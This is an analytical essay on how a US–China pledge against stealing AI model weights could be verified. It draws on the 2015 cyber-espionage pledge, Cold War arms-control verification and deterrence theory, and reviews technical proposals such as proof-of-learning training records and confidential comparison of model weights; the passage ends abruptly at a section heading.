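The decline began a year before the pledge, so neither the pledge nor the threat of sanctions can have started it. Obama authorised sanctions for hacking in April 2015, and the press reported only late that summer that his officials were preparing to use them against China. The charges against five Chinese army officers fit the start of the decline better, because prosecutors announced them in May 2014, when FireEye's count was still near its peak. But Xi was also tightening his control over the army and over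 hacking in those months, so the timing doesn't show whether the decline came from American pressure or Chinese politics.

The threat of sanctions is a better explanation for the drop in the summer of 2015. FireEye also suggested that China wanted to avoid embarrassing publicity during Xi's visit. If that had been the only reason, the hackers should have returned once he was home, but the count stayed low for at least eight months. This suggests that the pledge, or China's fear of the consequences of breaking it, helped keep the count down.

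Chua argues that the pledge accelerated the decline in intrusions. The monthly count fell from about 35 to 15, or 57%, in the nine months from December 2014 to August 2015, and from about 10 to 3, or 70%, in the nine months from September 2015 to May 2016. But with numbers this small, two undiscovered intrusions in May 2016 would reduce the second fall to 50% and reverse the conclusion. The monthly figures also became steadier, but this is expected of small counts even if nobody's behaviour has changed. If intrusions occur at random, monthly counts typically vary by about six around an average of 35 and by less than two around an average of 3.

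The Chinese army's reorganisation probably disrupted its hacking somewhat. FireEye's Mike Oppenheim suggested an "administrative lull" while the army combined its hacking units. But the main change, which put those units under a new Strategic Support Force, came only on 31 December 2015, too late to explain most of the decline. A lull should also have reduced hacking everywhere, but Reuters reported that several security companies had seen more Chinese spying on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea.

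Xi's campaign against corruption may explain more. A later FireEye article in The Cipher Brief described government hackers who had been working for private clients on the side. Stopping this would reduce commercial theft but not official espionage, which is roughly the pattern the companies saw. In that case, according to the article, China had agreed to stop operations it no longer wanted. Such work might also mean that some of the earlier thefts would not have violated the pledge, since officials may not have known about them.

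Better concealment is harder to rule out, but concealment would have had to improve enormously to explain the whole fall. If FireEye detected 30% of the Chinese intrusions among its customers in April 2014, its count of 70 would represent about 233 actual intrusions. If the hackers were just as active in May 2016 but FireEye found only five, its detection rate must have dropped to about 2%. That seems unlikely across 72 groups, especially as FireEye saw no coordinated change in their methods. One group replaced its tools after a report exposed them in late 2014, but another used the same tools and servers from mid-2014 until June 2016. A smaller improvement in concealment is quite plausible, but if it had halved the detection rate to 15%, the five detected intrusions would represent about 33 actual ones, still a fall of 86%.

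The shift towards targets with security value is partly an alternative to compliance and partly a form of it. A hacker who stops copying turbine designs and starts reading a foreign ministry's email is doing what the pledge allows. Reuters described two American companies that were hacked in 2016. Both held government contracts, so the intruders might have been after military information, but they might equally have been after the companies' own technology.

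Commercial hacking probably fell a great deal, for reasons that mostly predate the pledge, and the pledge then probably helped hold it down for a year or two. The hackers' return doesn't show which cause mattered most, since they might have come back because the reorganisation was finished or because a trade dispute had left China with less to gain from keeping the pledge.

### The arithmetic of silence

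If each theft has a probability d of being detected, and detections are independent, the chance that n thefts all go unnoticed is

P(silence) = (1 − d)ⁿ

If each theft has a 30% chance of being detected, the chance that five thefts all go undetected is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A year without a detected theft is therefore quite compatible with five thefts. The chance of detecting none falls below 5% only with nine or more thefts. If the detection rate were only 10%, five thefts would all go undetected 59% of the time, and the chance of detecting none would fall below 5% only with 29 or more.

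Thefts are seldom independent, which makes a lack of detections even less informative. If one unit carries out all five thefts using the same undiscovered software flaw, defenders will tend to catch all of them or none. In the extreme case, where they always catch all or none, the chance that all five go unnoticed is 70%, the same as for a single theft.

A fall in the number of detected thefts is similarly ambiguous, because that number depends on both how much a rival steals and how well it hides. If a rival commits twenty thefts and each has a 30% chance of being detected, investigators will detect six on average. If they detect only two the next year, the rival may have cut its thefts to about seven, or it may have stolen just as much and reduced the detection rate to 10%. To tell which happened, investigators need a separate estimate of the detection rate, for example from how often they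 catch friendly testers who imitate the rival's methods, or from how many old intrusions turn up later.

### Why counting works less well for AI models

FireEye could measure a trend because it had hundreds of break-ins to count. Only a handful of companies hold the most advanced secret models, and there seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of their weights. The count before a new pledge would therefore be zero, and another year at zero would not show whether the rival had changed its behaviour.

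Counting attempted break-ins at those companies would give larger numbers, but blocked attempts reveal little about the intruder's purpose, as those of 2015 showed. An intruder stopped at an employee's laptop might have been looking for model weights, customers' messages or something else.

The harm from model theft doesn't fall in proportion to the number of attempts. American industry is much better off if Chinese hackers steal from ten manufacturers instead of a hundred, but the first successful copy of an AI model may give a rival everything it wanted. Suppose a rival makes 20 attempts a year to steal a particular model, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the rival then makes only two attempts, but prepares them well enough to give each a 50% chance, the number of attempts falls by 90%, the same fall that Reuters reported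 for Chinese break-ins in 2016. The chance that the rival gets the model falls only to 75%.

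## Arms control standards of verification applied to model theft

Cold War arms control negotiators knew they could never be sure of finding every hidden missile. In 1985 SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that total certainty was unobtainable and asked what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. Negotiators aimed to detect any significant violation early enough to respond. That is a more sensible aim for a no-theft pledge than counting break-ins, but it is much harder to respond in time to a stolen AI model than to a hidden missile.

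### From "adequate" to "effective"

In the 1970s the United States wanted "adequate" verification of its arms treaties with the Soviet Union. *SALT II* (1979), a paper from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, defined this as a chance of timely discovery "high enough to deter a significant violation". Under this standard, the United States could question the Soviets on suspicion alone, and their answer would be further evidence. It didn't have to catch every technical breach or prove one beyond reasonable doubt.

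The researchers were optimistic because a major weapon took at least ten years to go from research to deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50% chance of noticing each of the four stages after research, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A model theft also has several stages, but an intruder can complete the last of them in a day, and one who evades the first alarm will probably evade the others.

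The treaties of the 1970s relied on satellites, radars and other equipment that each side operated from outside the other's territory. They also banned interfering with this equipment or hiding forbidden activities from it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* says the Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with a stricter one, "effective" verification, and put more weight on inspections inside the other country. The foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, citing a new missile and a missile-tracking radar. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* calls the radar at Krasnoyarsk, presumably the same one, a clear violation that made no military difference.

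Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, gave the best-known definition of effective verification at the 1988 Senate hearings on the INF Treaty. He said that if the Soviets exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* describes Reagan's standard in similar terms and adds that the ability to detect and respond deters violations. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's test and said verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

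In testimony described in a press report, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, Nitze admitted that the Soviets might hide some missiles. But he said they could keep a significant secret force only at great cost and risk, and would trust it less every year without flight tests. The Soviets did leave 72 missiles in Eastern Europe undeclared, and the United States learned of them only in 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its share. This omission was fairly small compared with the 1,846 declared missiles the Soviets destroyed under the treaty. A stolen model has neither of the weaknesses Nitze described, because it is cheap to hide and the thief can test it on a private server every day without anyone noticing.

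### Which theft is significant

Nuclear inspectors have put numbers on "significant" and "in time". The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) reports that both figures were still in use in December 2025.

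A bomb can be made with less than these quantities. The US Department of Energy uses a threshold of 4 kilograms for plutonium. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same, which its members might not want to pay for. The threshold therefore depends on budgets as well as physics.

The inspectors' deadline for detecting diversion depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The glossary estimates 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes guidance that detection time should roughly match this conversion time. The IAEA also sets a target for each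 state, such as a probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain period. The glossary gives no general figure for that probability.

The amount of data copied is a poor measure of a model theft, since a complete copy is worth far more than one that is mostly complete. Nuclear inspectors can detect diverted material by measuring what is left, but copying a model leaves the original intact, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

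A better measure is how far the stolen model is ahead of anything the rival could otherwise use. A pledge might define a significant model as one the rival would need at least six more months to match. This would exclude old models and any that the rival could replace with a free download. But the accuser would have to know how good the rival's own secret models were, and the stolen model's lead would change whenever somebody released a better one. A threshold based on training computation would be easier to apply, but it would still cover obsolete models and might miss a small model that was unusually good at, say, finding flaws in software.

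The two sides would also have to agree on what kind of advantage counts, because Nitze meant a military one, while the 2015 pledge protected companies. Baker's addition would help with blocked break-ins and small distillation campaigns (if the pledge covered distillation), because many minor incidents could show that a rival was ignoring the pledge before any of them did serious harm.

### A timeline for a stolen model

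If a thief has suitable chips ready, unencrypted weights, like plutonium metal, need only days of preparation. By the nuclear rule, the victim should detect the theft within about ten days. Mandiant's median time to discover espionage was 122 days. If the chance of discovery were the same every day, that median would imply a chance of about 0.6% each day and about 5.5% within ten days. A 90% chance within ten days would require a daily chance of about 21%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the chance varies from day to day and the median leaves out intrusions that nobody ever found.

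Detection also has to come early in the model's useful life, meaning the time until the rival would have had an equally good model anyway. Suppose the thief needs ten days to get the copy running, and the victim's government needs 180 days after detection to identify the culprit and respond. Suppose too that the copy is equally valuable on every day of its useful life, and that the response ends all use of it. The share of the benefit that the response denies is then

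(U − D − 180) / (U − 10)

Here U is the useful life and D is the detection delay, both in days from the theft. If the result is negative, the response comes too late to deny the thief any benefit.

| Detected after | 6-month life | 12-month life | 24-month life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0% | 48% | 74% |
| 122 days | 0% | 18% | 59% |
| 393 days | 0% | 0% | 22% |

The 14-day detection time is Mandiant's median for all intrusions, and the 393-day time is its average for the BRICKSTORM cases. If a model is useful for only six months, even detection on the first day would leave the government too little time to respond. Cutting the response time to 30 days would greatly increase the share denied for such a model, to 80% after a 14-day detection. But governments rarely attribute an intrusion and agree on a response within a month.

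These figures overstate how much of the benefit the response denies the thief, because a stolen model is usually most valuable when it is new. If the model's value falls steadily to zero over 12 months, the response denies only 23% of the benefit when the theft is detected at 14 days, and 3% when it is detected at 122 days. The thief can also use the copy to generate training data for its own next model, and no later response can take that benefit away.

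Theft of the newest model may still matter even if better models arrive quickly. If a rival uses the stolen model to speed up its own research, a few months may be enough to gain a lasting advantage. Faster progress also gives the victim less time to respond. Theft hardly matters, though, when a model has only a month of useful life left.

### What to do after detection

The table assumes the government can end all use of the copy, which is the least realistic part of the calculation. The government might break into the servers and delete the files, but it could not delete a copy kept on a drive in a safe. Export controls on chips could limit how many users the stolen model served, but they would barely affect a small military research group. A ban on products built with the model would hurt a company more than an army. The developer could also make the copy obsolete sooner by releasing its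 next model early, perhaps with less testing than it would like.

Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that detection alone doesn't deter cheating. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) considers four possible consequences for a violator: a reaction by world opinion, a political response from the injured country, military measures that restore the earlier balance, and measures that go further. In his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", Iklé was sceptical about world opinion because people soon forget. According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001), he also expected injured countries to drop sanctions that threatened policies they cared about more. A government might do this after a model theft if it were in trade talks with the thief.

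Iklé thought that restoring the balance was also a poor deterrent, because a cheater who risks only returning to where it started has little to lose. Suppose a violation brings a gain of G and the chance of getting caught is p. If the victim can cancel the gain, it also has to impose a penalty of more than

G × (1 − p) / p

to make cheating a bad bet. With a 30% chance of detection, this is about 2.3 times the gain. A model thief keeps the gain even when caught, so the penalty has to exceed G/p, or about 3.3 times the gain.

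The gap between the two penalties always equals the gain, so it matters more as detection improves and both penalties shrink. At a 90% chance of detection, a penalty of only about 0.11 times the gain is enough to deter a violation if the victim can cancel the gain, but deterring model theft takes about 1.1 times the gain. With good enough detection, a small penalty can therefore deter violations of a missile treaty, while the penalty for model theft always has to exceed the gain. If investigators can attribute only half of the detected thefts to a government, the required penalty doubles.

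A penalty that large would also hurt whoever imposed it. Iklé said that countries had to be ready for a "double sacrifice" of higher defence spending and the risk of more intense military competition. Roberts observes that governments seldom punish cheating that doesn't endanger them, so other countries might not join in. A country whose companies were using a cheap copy of an American model would have even less reason to help punish the theft.

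### How wrong accusations weaken deterrence

Governments also sometimes blame the wrong party or accuse a state of something that never happened. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) analyses how such mistakes affect potential attackers. It distinguishes false alarms, where no attack took place, from detection failures and from misidentification, where the victim blames the wrong attacker.

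In 1998, for instance, American investigators first blamed Iraq for break-ins at US military networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Arms control has had false alarms too. In 1987 Reagan accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaking a treaty that limited the size of nuclear tests. Hafemeister, who had worked on the question at the State Department, says the estimates of the Soviet tests' size corrected far too little for geological differences between the American and Soviet test sites. The United States dropped the charge in 1990 after measurements at the Soviet site. A test for model theft with badly chosen controls could produce a false accusation in much the same way.

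In the model, one of several potential attackers gets a chance to attack. The defender then sees some evidence, or none, and estimates how likely each suspect is to be guilty. Retaliating against the attacker benefits the defender, but retaliating against an innocent suspect brings a net loss. The defender therefore retaliates only if it is sure enough of the suspect's guilt.

A state deciding whether to steal a model compares the gain with how much stealing would increase its chance of being punished. Suppose it faces a 60% chance of punishment if it steals and a 20% chance if it doesn't, because investigators sometimes blame it wrongly. Stealing then adds 40 percentage points to its risk. If the state were as likely to be punished when innocent as when guilty, stealing would add nothing to its risk.

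If one state starts stealing more, other states can also steal more safely, because investigators will be quicker to suspect that state and slower to suspect the rest. If Washington assumed that every model theft was Chinese, a third country could steal models without being suspected. China could then point to that country's thefts to cast doubt on accusations against itself.

Better evidence can make attacks more common. Baliga and colleagues give an example with one potential attacker and one kind of ambiguous clue, which appears after three-quarters of attacks and in one-quarter of cases without an attack. The defender is willing to retaliate if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The attacker gains one-third as much from an attack as it loses from being punished.

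In equilibrium (where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone), the attacker attacks a quarter of the time. On average, 16 cases would include 4 attacks, 3 of which leave the clue, and 12 cases without an attack, 3 of which also produce it. So when the clue appears, there is a 50% chance that the attacker is guilty. The defender retaliates two-thirds of the time when it sees the clue, which is just often enough to make the attacker indifferent between attacking and not attacking.

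Now suppose investigators discover a second clue that proves guilt but appears in only a quarter of attacks. Half of attacks still leave just the ambiguous clue, and the remaining quarter leave none. If the attacker behaved as before, 16 cases would include 2 attacks with only the ambiguous clue and 3 false alarms. The chance of guilt after that clue would be only 40%, too low for the defender to retaliate. The attacker would then risk punishment in only a quarter of attacks, which is less than its gain of one-third, so it would attack more often. In the new equilibrium, it attacks one-third of the time.

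If a fingerprint planted in an AI model identified some stolen copies with near certainty, officials might grow reluctant to act on weaker evidence when the fingerprint didn't appear. This reluctance does harm when such proof is rare. In this example, proof that appeared in more than a third of attacks would be enough by itself to deter the attacker.

In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, as does detecting more attacks whose culprits the defender can identify correctly. But detecting more attacks can backfire if the new evidence points to the wrong suspect. In one example, Iran gets better at detecting Israeli attacks, but many of the newly detected ones appear to come from Saudi Arabia. Iran becomes too unsure to retaliate against either country, and both then attack at every opportunity. An AI developer that detects more intrusions through shared relay networks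 might have a similar problem.

A defender can usually do better by committing to a retaliation policy in advance, because potential attackers then expect punishment even when carrying it out would no longer suit the defender. But the best policy may involve less retaliation when the evidence is ambiguous. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019) recommends retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. For model theft, a government could announce beforehand what it would do if, for example, weight comparisons and intelligence both pointed to the same state.

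The model assumes that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is and that a defender who is certain of the culprit wants to retaliate. Iklé's argument gives good reason to doubt the second assumption. The model is therefore more useful for understanding how the quality of evidence changes deterrence than for predicting whether a government would punish a theft.

### An agreement nobody could verify

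Some arms agreements have not provided for verification. According to *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), these are agreements where either the parties trust each other enough or violations would be so obvious or so unimportant that nobody needs to look for them. A no-theft pledge between the United States and China would meet neither condition.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had little military value. Violations are hard to detect because the treaty allows defensive research, and much of the equipment also has civilian uses. A government can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's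 sponsors, had a veto there.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a violation, but the Soviets blamed contaminated meat, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

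By Nitze's test, this was a complete failure. The violation was large, other governments couldn't prove it for years, and the Soviet Union had the benefit of its weapons throughout. Sceptics conclude that an unverified promise disarms only the states that keep it. The treaty may also have failed to reassure the Soviet side, since some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

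The convention's defenders can reply that it didn't disarm the United States, which had already given up its weapons. It also made such weapons illegal, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to hide its programme and made the defector's evidence embarrassing. After Yeltsin's admission, the United States, Britain and Russia set up a joint process to bring Russia into full compliance, including visits to suspect sites. That process later stalled, but without the treaty the United States and Britain would have had much less basis for demanding it.

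The right reading for a no-theft pledge depends on what the pledge forbids. The United States has long said that it doesn't steal secrets to help its companies, so it would give up little by repeating the 2015 promise, provided its AI developers didn't relax their security. A ban on stealing models for any purpose would be riskier, because American intelligence agencies would have to stop copying Chinese military models, while China could go on copying American ones with a fairly good chance of escaping detection.

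A pledge would probably also create a weaker norm than the convention did. Few governments defend germ warfare, but nearly all governments spy, and some would regard a rival's AI model as a legitimate target. A pledge would still let a victim accuse the thief of breaking its word, even if the thief had broken no other international rule. But states can abuse the right to complain. In 2022 Russia became the first country to use the convention's complaint procedure, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running a biological weapons programme. The Security Council rejected its request for an investigation, which only Russia and China supported.

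## Inspections and records that could confirm or clear a suspicion

A state that did not steal a model has good reason to help investigators confirm that. Training a large model takes weeks and produces a long series of saved files, so a developer that trained its own model should have plenty of evidence. Comparing the suspect model's weights with the original's would settle many cases faster, but each side would need to be sure that the other couldn't keep a copy of its weights. Researchers have tried parts of both methods, but neither is ready for use in a dispute between governments.

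### Checkpoints as proof of origin

During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, so they can restart after a failure. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed using checkpoints to settle who owns a stolen model. The owner gives a verifier the checkpoints and the data used between them. The verifier repeats the training from some checkpoints and checks whether it arrives at the next ones. A thief who took only the finished weights would have to invent the whole series. In a dispute between states, a suspect could use the same kind of record to show that its model began as random numbers.

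The repeated training never produces exactly the same weights, because computers add long lists of numbers in varying orders and round differently each time, so the verifier has to allow for small differences. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the allowance should be larger than the rounding differences but far smaller than the distance between separate training runs. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues note in *SciCheck* (2026) that researchers have still built false records that pass the check and take less computation than honest training.

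### A protocol for checking the record

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) aims to stop forgers who are willing to spend more than honest training would cost. One use it lists is checking that a developer did not start from an earlier model's weights, for example to save computing by copying someone else's work.

Before training, the developer calculates a seed, s, from its data:

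s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items of training data, r is a random number that the developer picks, and ∘ means joining the codes end to end. Public formulas turn the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the data. To start from a stolen model and pretend that its weights were random, a thief would need data and a value of r that produce those weights. Changing a single character of the data produces completely different starting weights, so the thief could only search by guessing.

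The developer then trains the model, saves checkpoints, and gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier works through the record as follows:

1. Recalculate the seed, and reject the record if the starting weights don't match it.
2. Test a 1% sample of the data from each stretch between two checkpoints. Models briefly remember what they have just read, so the checkpoint right after a stretch should predict that stretch's text unusually well.
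3. Measure how far the weights moved in each stretch, and check that the model's performance on text kept out of training changes smoothly.
4. Repeat the training for every suspicious stretch and a few random ones, and compare the results with the saved weights.

The memory test in step 2 uses the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W,

M(d, W) = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on d

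M should jump at the checkpoint that follows the training on d. An invented checkpoint shows no such jump.

The new tests take about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training. For a training run that took 26 days on 10,000 chips, that is about eight hours on the same chips, or a month on 100 chips. Repeating stretches of the training takes additional compute. The main experiment had 18 stretches, so each repeat added almost 6% of the original compute.

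The most natural way for a thief to forge a training record is to train its own model for a while, switch to the stolen one, and present the two as a single run. Choi and colleagues joined two runs of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in this way. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data from before the join. Spreading the jump over several made-up checkpoints didn't hide the join, because those checkpoints showed no memorization of their data either.

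The tests are weaker against undeclared data, since the verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. Repeating the right stretch of training would expose the extra data, but the verifier would probably miss a modest amount added in a few stretches. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts, because the developer can't fix that data in advance. A thief could therefore present an accurate record of training an ordinary model and claim that reinforcement learning turned it into the stolen one. Comparing the final weights with the last recorded checkpoint should catch this.

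Even a perfect training record can't rule out that the developer trained its new model on a stolen copy's answers, because a record of that training would also be genuine.

The developer also has to plan for this before training begins, because a model trained without the seed can't pass the first step. A missing record is therefore not evidence of theft.

### Newer kinds of record

In SciCheck, the developer publishes hash codes of its checkpoints while it trains, and a random number created later determines which stretches the verifier repeats. Codes published before an alleged theft would be especially good evidence of independent work. If a share f of the stretches is invented, checking k of them catches at least one with a probability of at least

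1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 10% of the stretches in a training record are invented, checking 30 at random gives a 96% chance of catching at least one. But a splice may affect only one stretch in 1,000, which lowers the chance to 3%. A verifier would still need tests that take little compute to run on every stretch. Nguyen and colleagues tried their method only on models with up to 500,000 parameters.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn removed the rounding differences altogether. Its software does every sum in a fixed order, so anyone can repeat a training step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same result. A forger therefore has no margin of error to exploit. Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters this way, at about five times the usual cost. It also published all of the training data, which a developer with secrets would refuse to do.

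In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) propose a signed record that discloses much less. Software records a summary of every update and repeats a random 1% of the updates during training. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, this slowed training by at most 19% and detected the added data that Choi and colleagues' memory test misses. However, the practical version relies on a disguised program running on the developer's own computers, and assumes the developer can't alter it. That assumption may be reasonable for academic researchers, but a government with a good intelligence service could probably alter the program.

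A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this problem, because it lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. But these proofs are slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a 26-day training run would take about 71 years on the same chips.

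*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cuts the proving time to about two minutes for the main calculations of a 13-billion-parameter model, but it proves only how well a hidden model scores on texts that an auditor chooses, so a stolen model would pass just as easily. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that such proofs could eventually cover the largest training runs, but notes that enforcement currently rests on developers' own reports.

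### Comparing two secret models

Directly comparing two models' weights can show almost beyond doubt that one is a copy of the other, even after heavy retraining. The comparison is hard to arrange because it requires access to both sets of weights, and both are secret.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, describes an arrangement that could be adapted to investigate a suspected theft. The developer first hands over only hash codes of its files. It then checks that a small cluster of computers has no permanent storage and can't communicate with the outside world. The real files go in only after that check, and the cluster runs the agreed test. For this use, both sides would load their weights, and the cluster would output only "related" or "unrelated".

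Each side could bring only a small part of its model to the facility, because one good comparison method usually needs only the embedding table. In a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 8,000 numbers for each, stored at two bytes a number, the table is 2.4 gigabytes, or about 0.1% of a trillion-parameter model. If the table leaked from the facility, the rival would get a fragment that can't run. A guilty state might replace its table beforehand, so inspectors would probably want a few other layers too.

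The facility could also run the test that Thakur and Khoury (2026) describe in *Training Leaves Traces*. In trials on small models, the test perfectly separated altered copies from both distilled and independent models, the most important distinction here.

Some chips can keep data encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. *TRUCE* (2024) proposes using them to test a secret model on secret questions, and they could also be used to compare the secret model with a second one. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. China would also have to trust an American chip designer.

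Cryptography might remove the need for a shared machine. Each side could publish a short summary of its weights with a zero-knowledge proof that it had calculated the summary correctly, and anyone could then compare the summaries. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes this kind of proof for a model's fingerprint. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues built a more general system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), which can prove the result of any agreed calculation on hidden weights. They demonstrated it on image-recognition and recommendation models, which are far smaller than leading language models.

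All of these methods assume that both sides provide the right files. A guilty state could submit a model it did not steal. If the suspect model is publicly available, inspectors could send the same prompts to the public service and to the submitted file, and check that the answers agree. They cannot do this for a model that a military keeps secret. The accuser could also cheat by stealing the suspect's weights and presenting them as its own, so it should have deposited a hash of its model before the dispute began.

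The chips and the comparison methods exist, but no two rival developers seem to have compared secret models in any of these ways.

### What carries over from plans to limit AI development

Most work on verifying AI agreements concerns limits on developing and using AI, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size. Two 2025 reports, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues), describe the verification options in detail. Neither is about theft, so only some of their ideas are useful here.

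In a report from Oxford, Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan requires monitoring devices in data centres and a "mutually verified data center", which both sides have checked and which can run tests without revealing private data. Such a centre would also work well for investigating suspected theft. It might be easier to build for that purpose, since comparing weights takes far less computing than repeating parts of a training run.

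Monitoring large-scale computing is a poor way to detect the use of stolen models. In a RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues look for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, but a stolen one-terabyte model can run on sixteen. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* offers ways to show that a data centre isn't training a leading model, but a data centre that only used a stolen model to answer questions would pass.

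But the same monitoring could help clear an innocent state. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a data centre's declared work with measurements such as its power use. A state with records checked this way could show that it had used enough computing to train the model in question. An advanced model with no training run in the records would be suspicious.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes devices that record a hash code of everything passing through a data centre's cables, so that an auditor can later demand the data behind any code. At the victim's data centre, the devices could record the weights leaving through the cables, and an intruder would find that record hard to erase. They wouldn't record someone carrying a drive out of the door. Nobody has built the device yet, though the researchers think a small team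 could make a demonstration version in a few months.

People are a more promising source of evidence, because an engineer can report a theft however few chips the stolen model uses. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly simple to set up, but are unsure how well they would work, which depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. A theft is easier to hide from these methods than a secret training run because it can involve fewer people. If each participant has a 1% chance of speaking up, a project with 500 people has a 99% chance of exposure, while a group of 12 has an 11% chance.

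Interviews might work better than these numbers suggest. People who trained a model should be able to describe failed experiments and explain odd choices. A team that had copied a model would have to invent this history and keep it consistent when inspectors questioned each member separately.

Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of research, but that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. Inspections are a weaker substitute when the concern is theft, because an inspector can count the chips in a room but can't tell by looking at them whose model they are running.

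### Why an innocent state might refuse

Inspections also reveal information unrelated to any violation. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare largely because monitoring close enough to prove compliance may also show a rival where a state is weak. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency–security trade-off and regard it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

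The trade-off is unusually severe for AI models. An inspector at a missile base may learn how many missiles it has but can't take any, whereas an inspector with access to a model's weights could copy them, which is the theft the pledge forbids. A dishonest government could therefore make accusations just to get access. Even if each inspection had only a 2% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak in ten inspections would be about 18%.

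Training records are in one respect more sensitive than weights, because they contain the data and methods that produced the model. Choi and colleagues' protocol reveals both to the verifier, and they left the task of keeping them confidential to later research. A sensible inspection would start with a confidential comparison and request training records only if the result was unclear.

An innocent state may have more secrets to lose from an inspection than a guilty one, because the original developer already knows most of what a stolen model contains but may know little about a model that the suspect built itself. Refusing an inspection is therefore weaker evidence of guilt than it seems, though it would become stronger evidence if inspections protected secrets better. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state is guilty, and that 80% of guilty states and 60% of innocent ones would refuse.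 A refusal would raise the chance of guilt only to 25%. If better confidentiality cut the refusal rate among innocent states to 10%, and guilty states refused as often as before, a refusal would raise the chance to 67%.

### Models kept in undeclared places

An inspection can clear a particular model, but it can't show that a state has no stolen model elsewhere. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres, because few companies make the chips and the data centres may be hard to find.

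Tracking chips makes sense when the concern is a large training run, but it is unlikely to reveal a stolen model. If a state has a million AI chips, the sixteen needed to run the model are 0.0016% of the total, and no inventory is likely to be that accurate. The accuser could ask to inspect a particular site, but someone could carry the weights away on a portable drive before the inspectors arrived. A whistleblower or a spy would have a better chance of finding the copy.

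### Raising a suspicion in private

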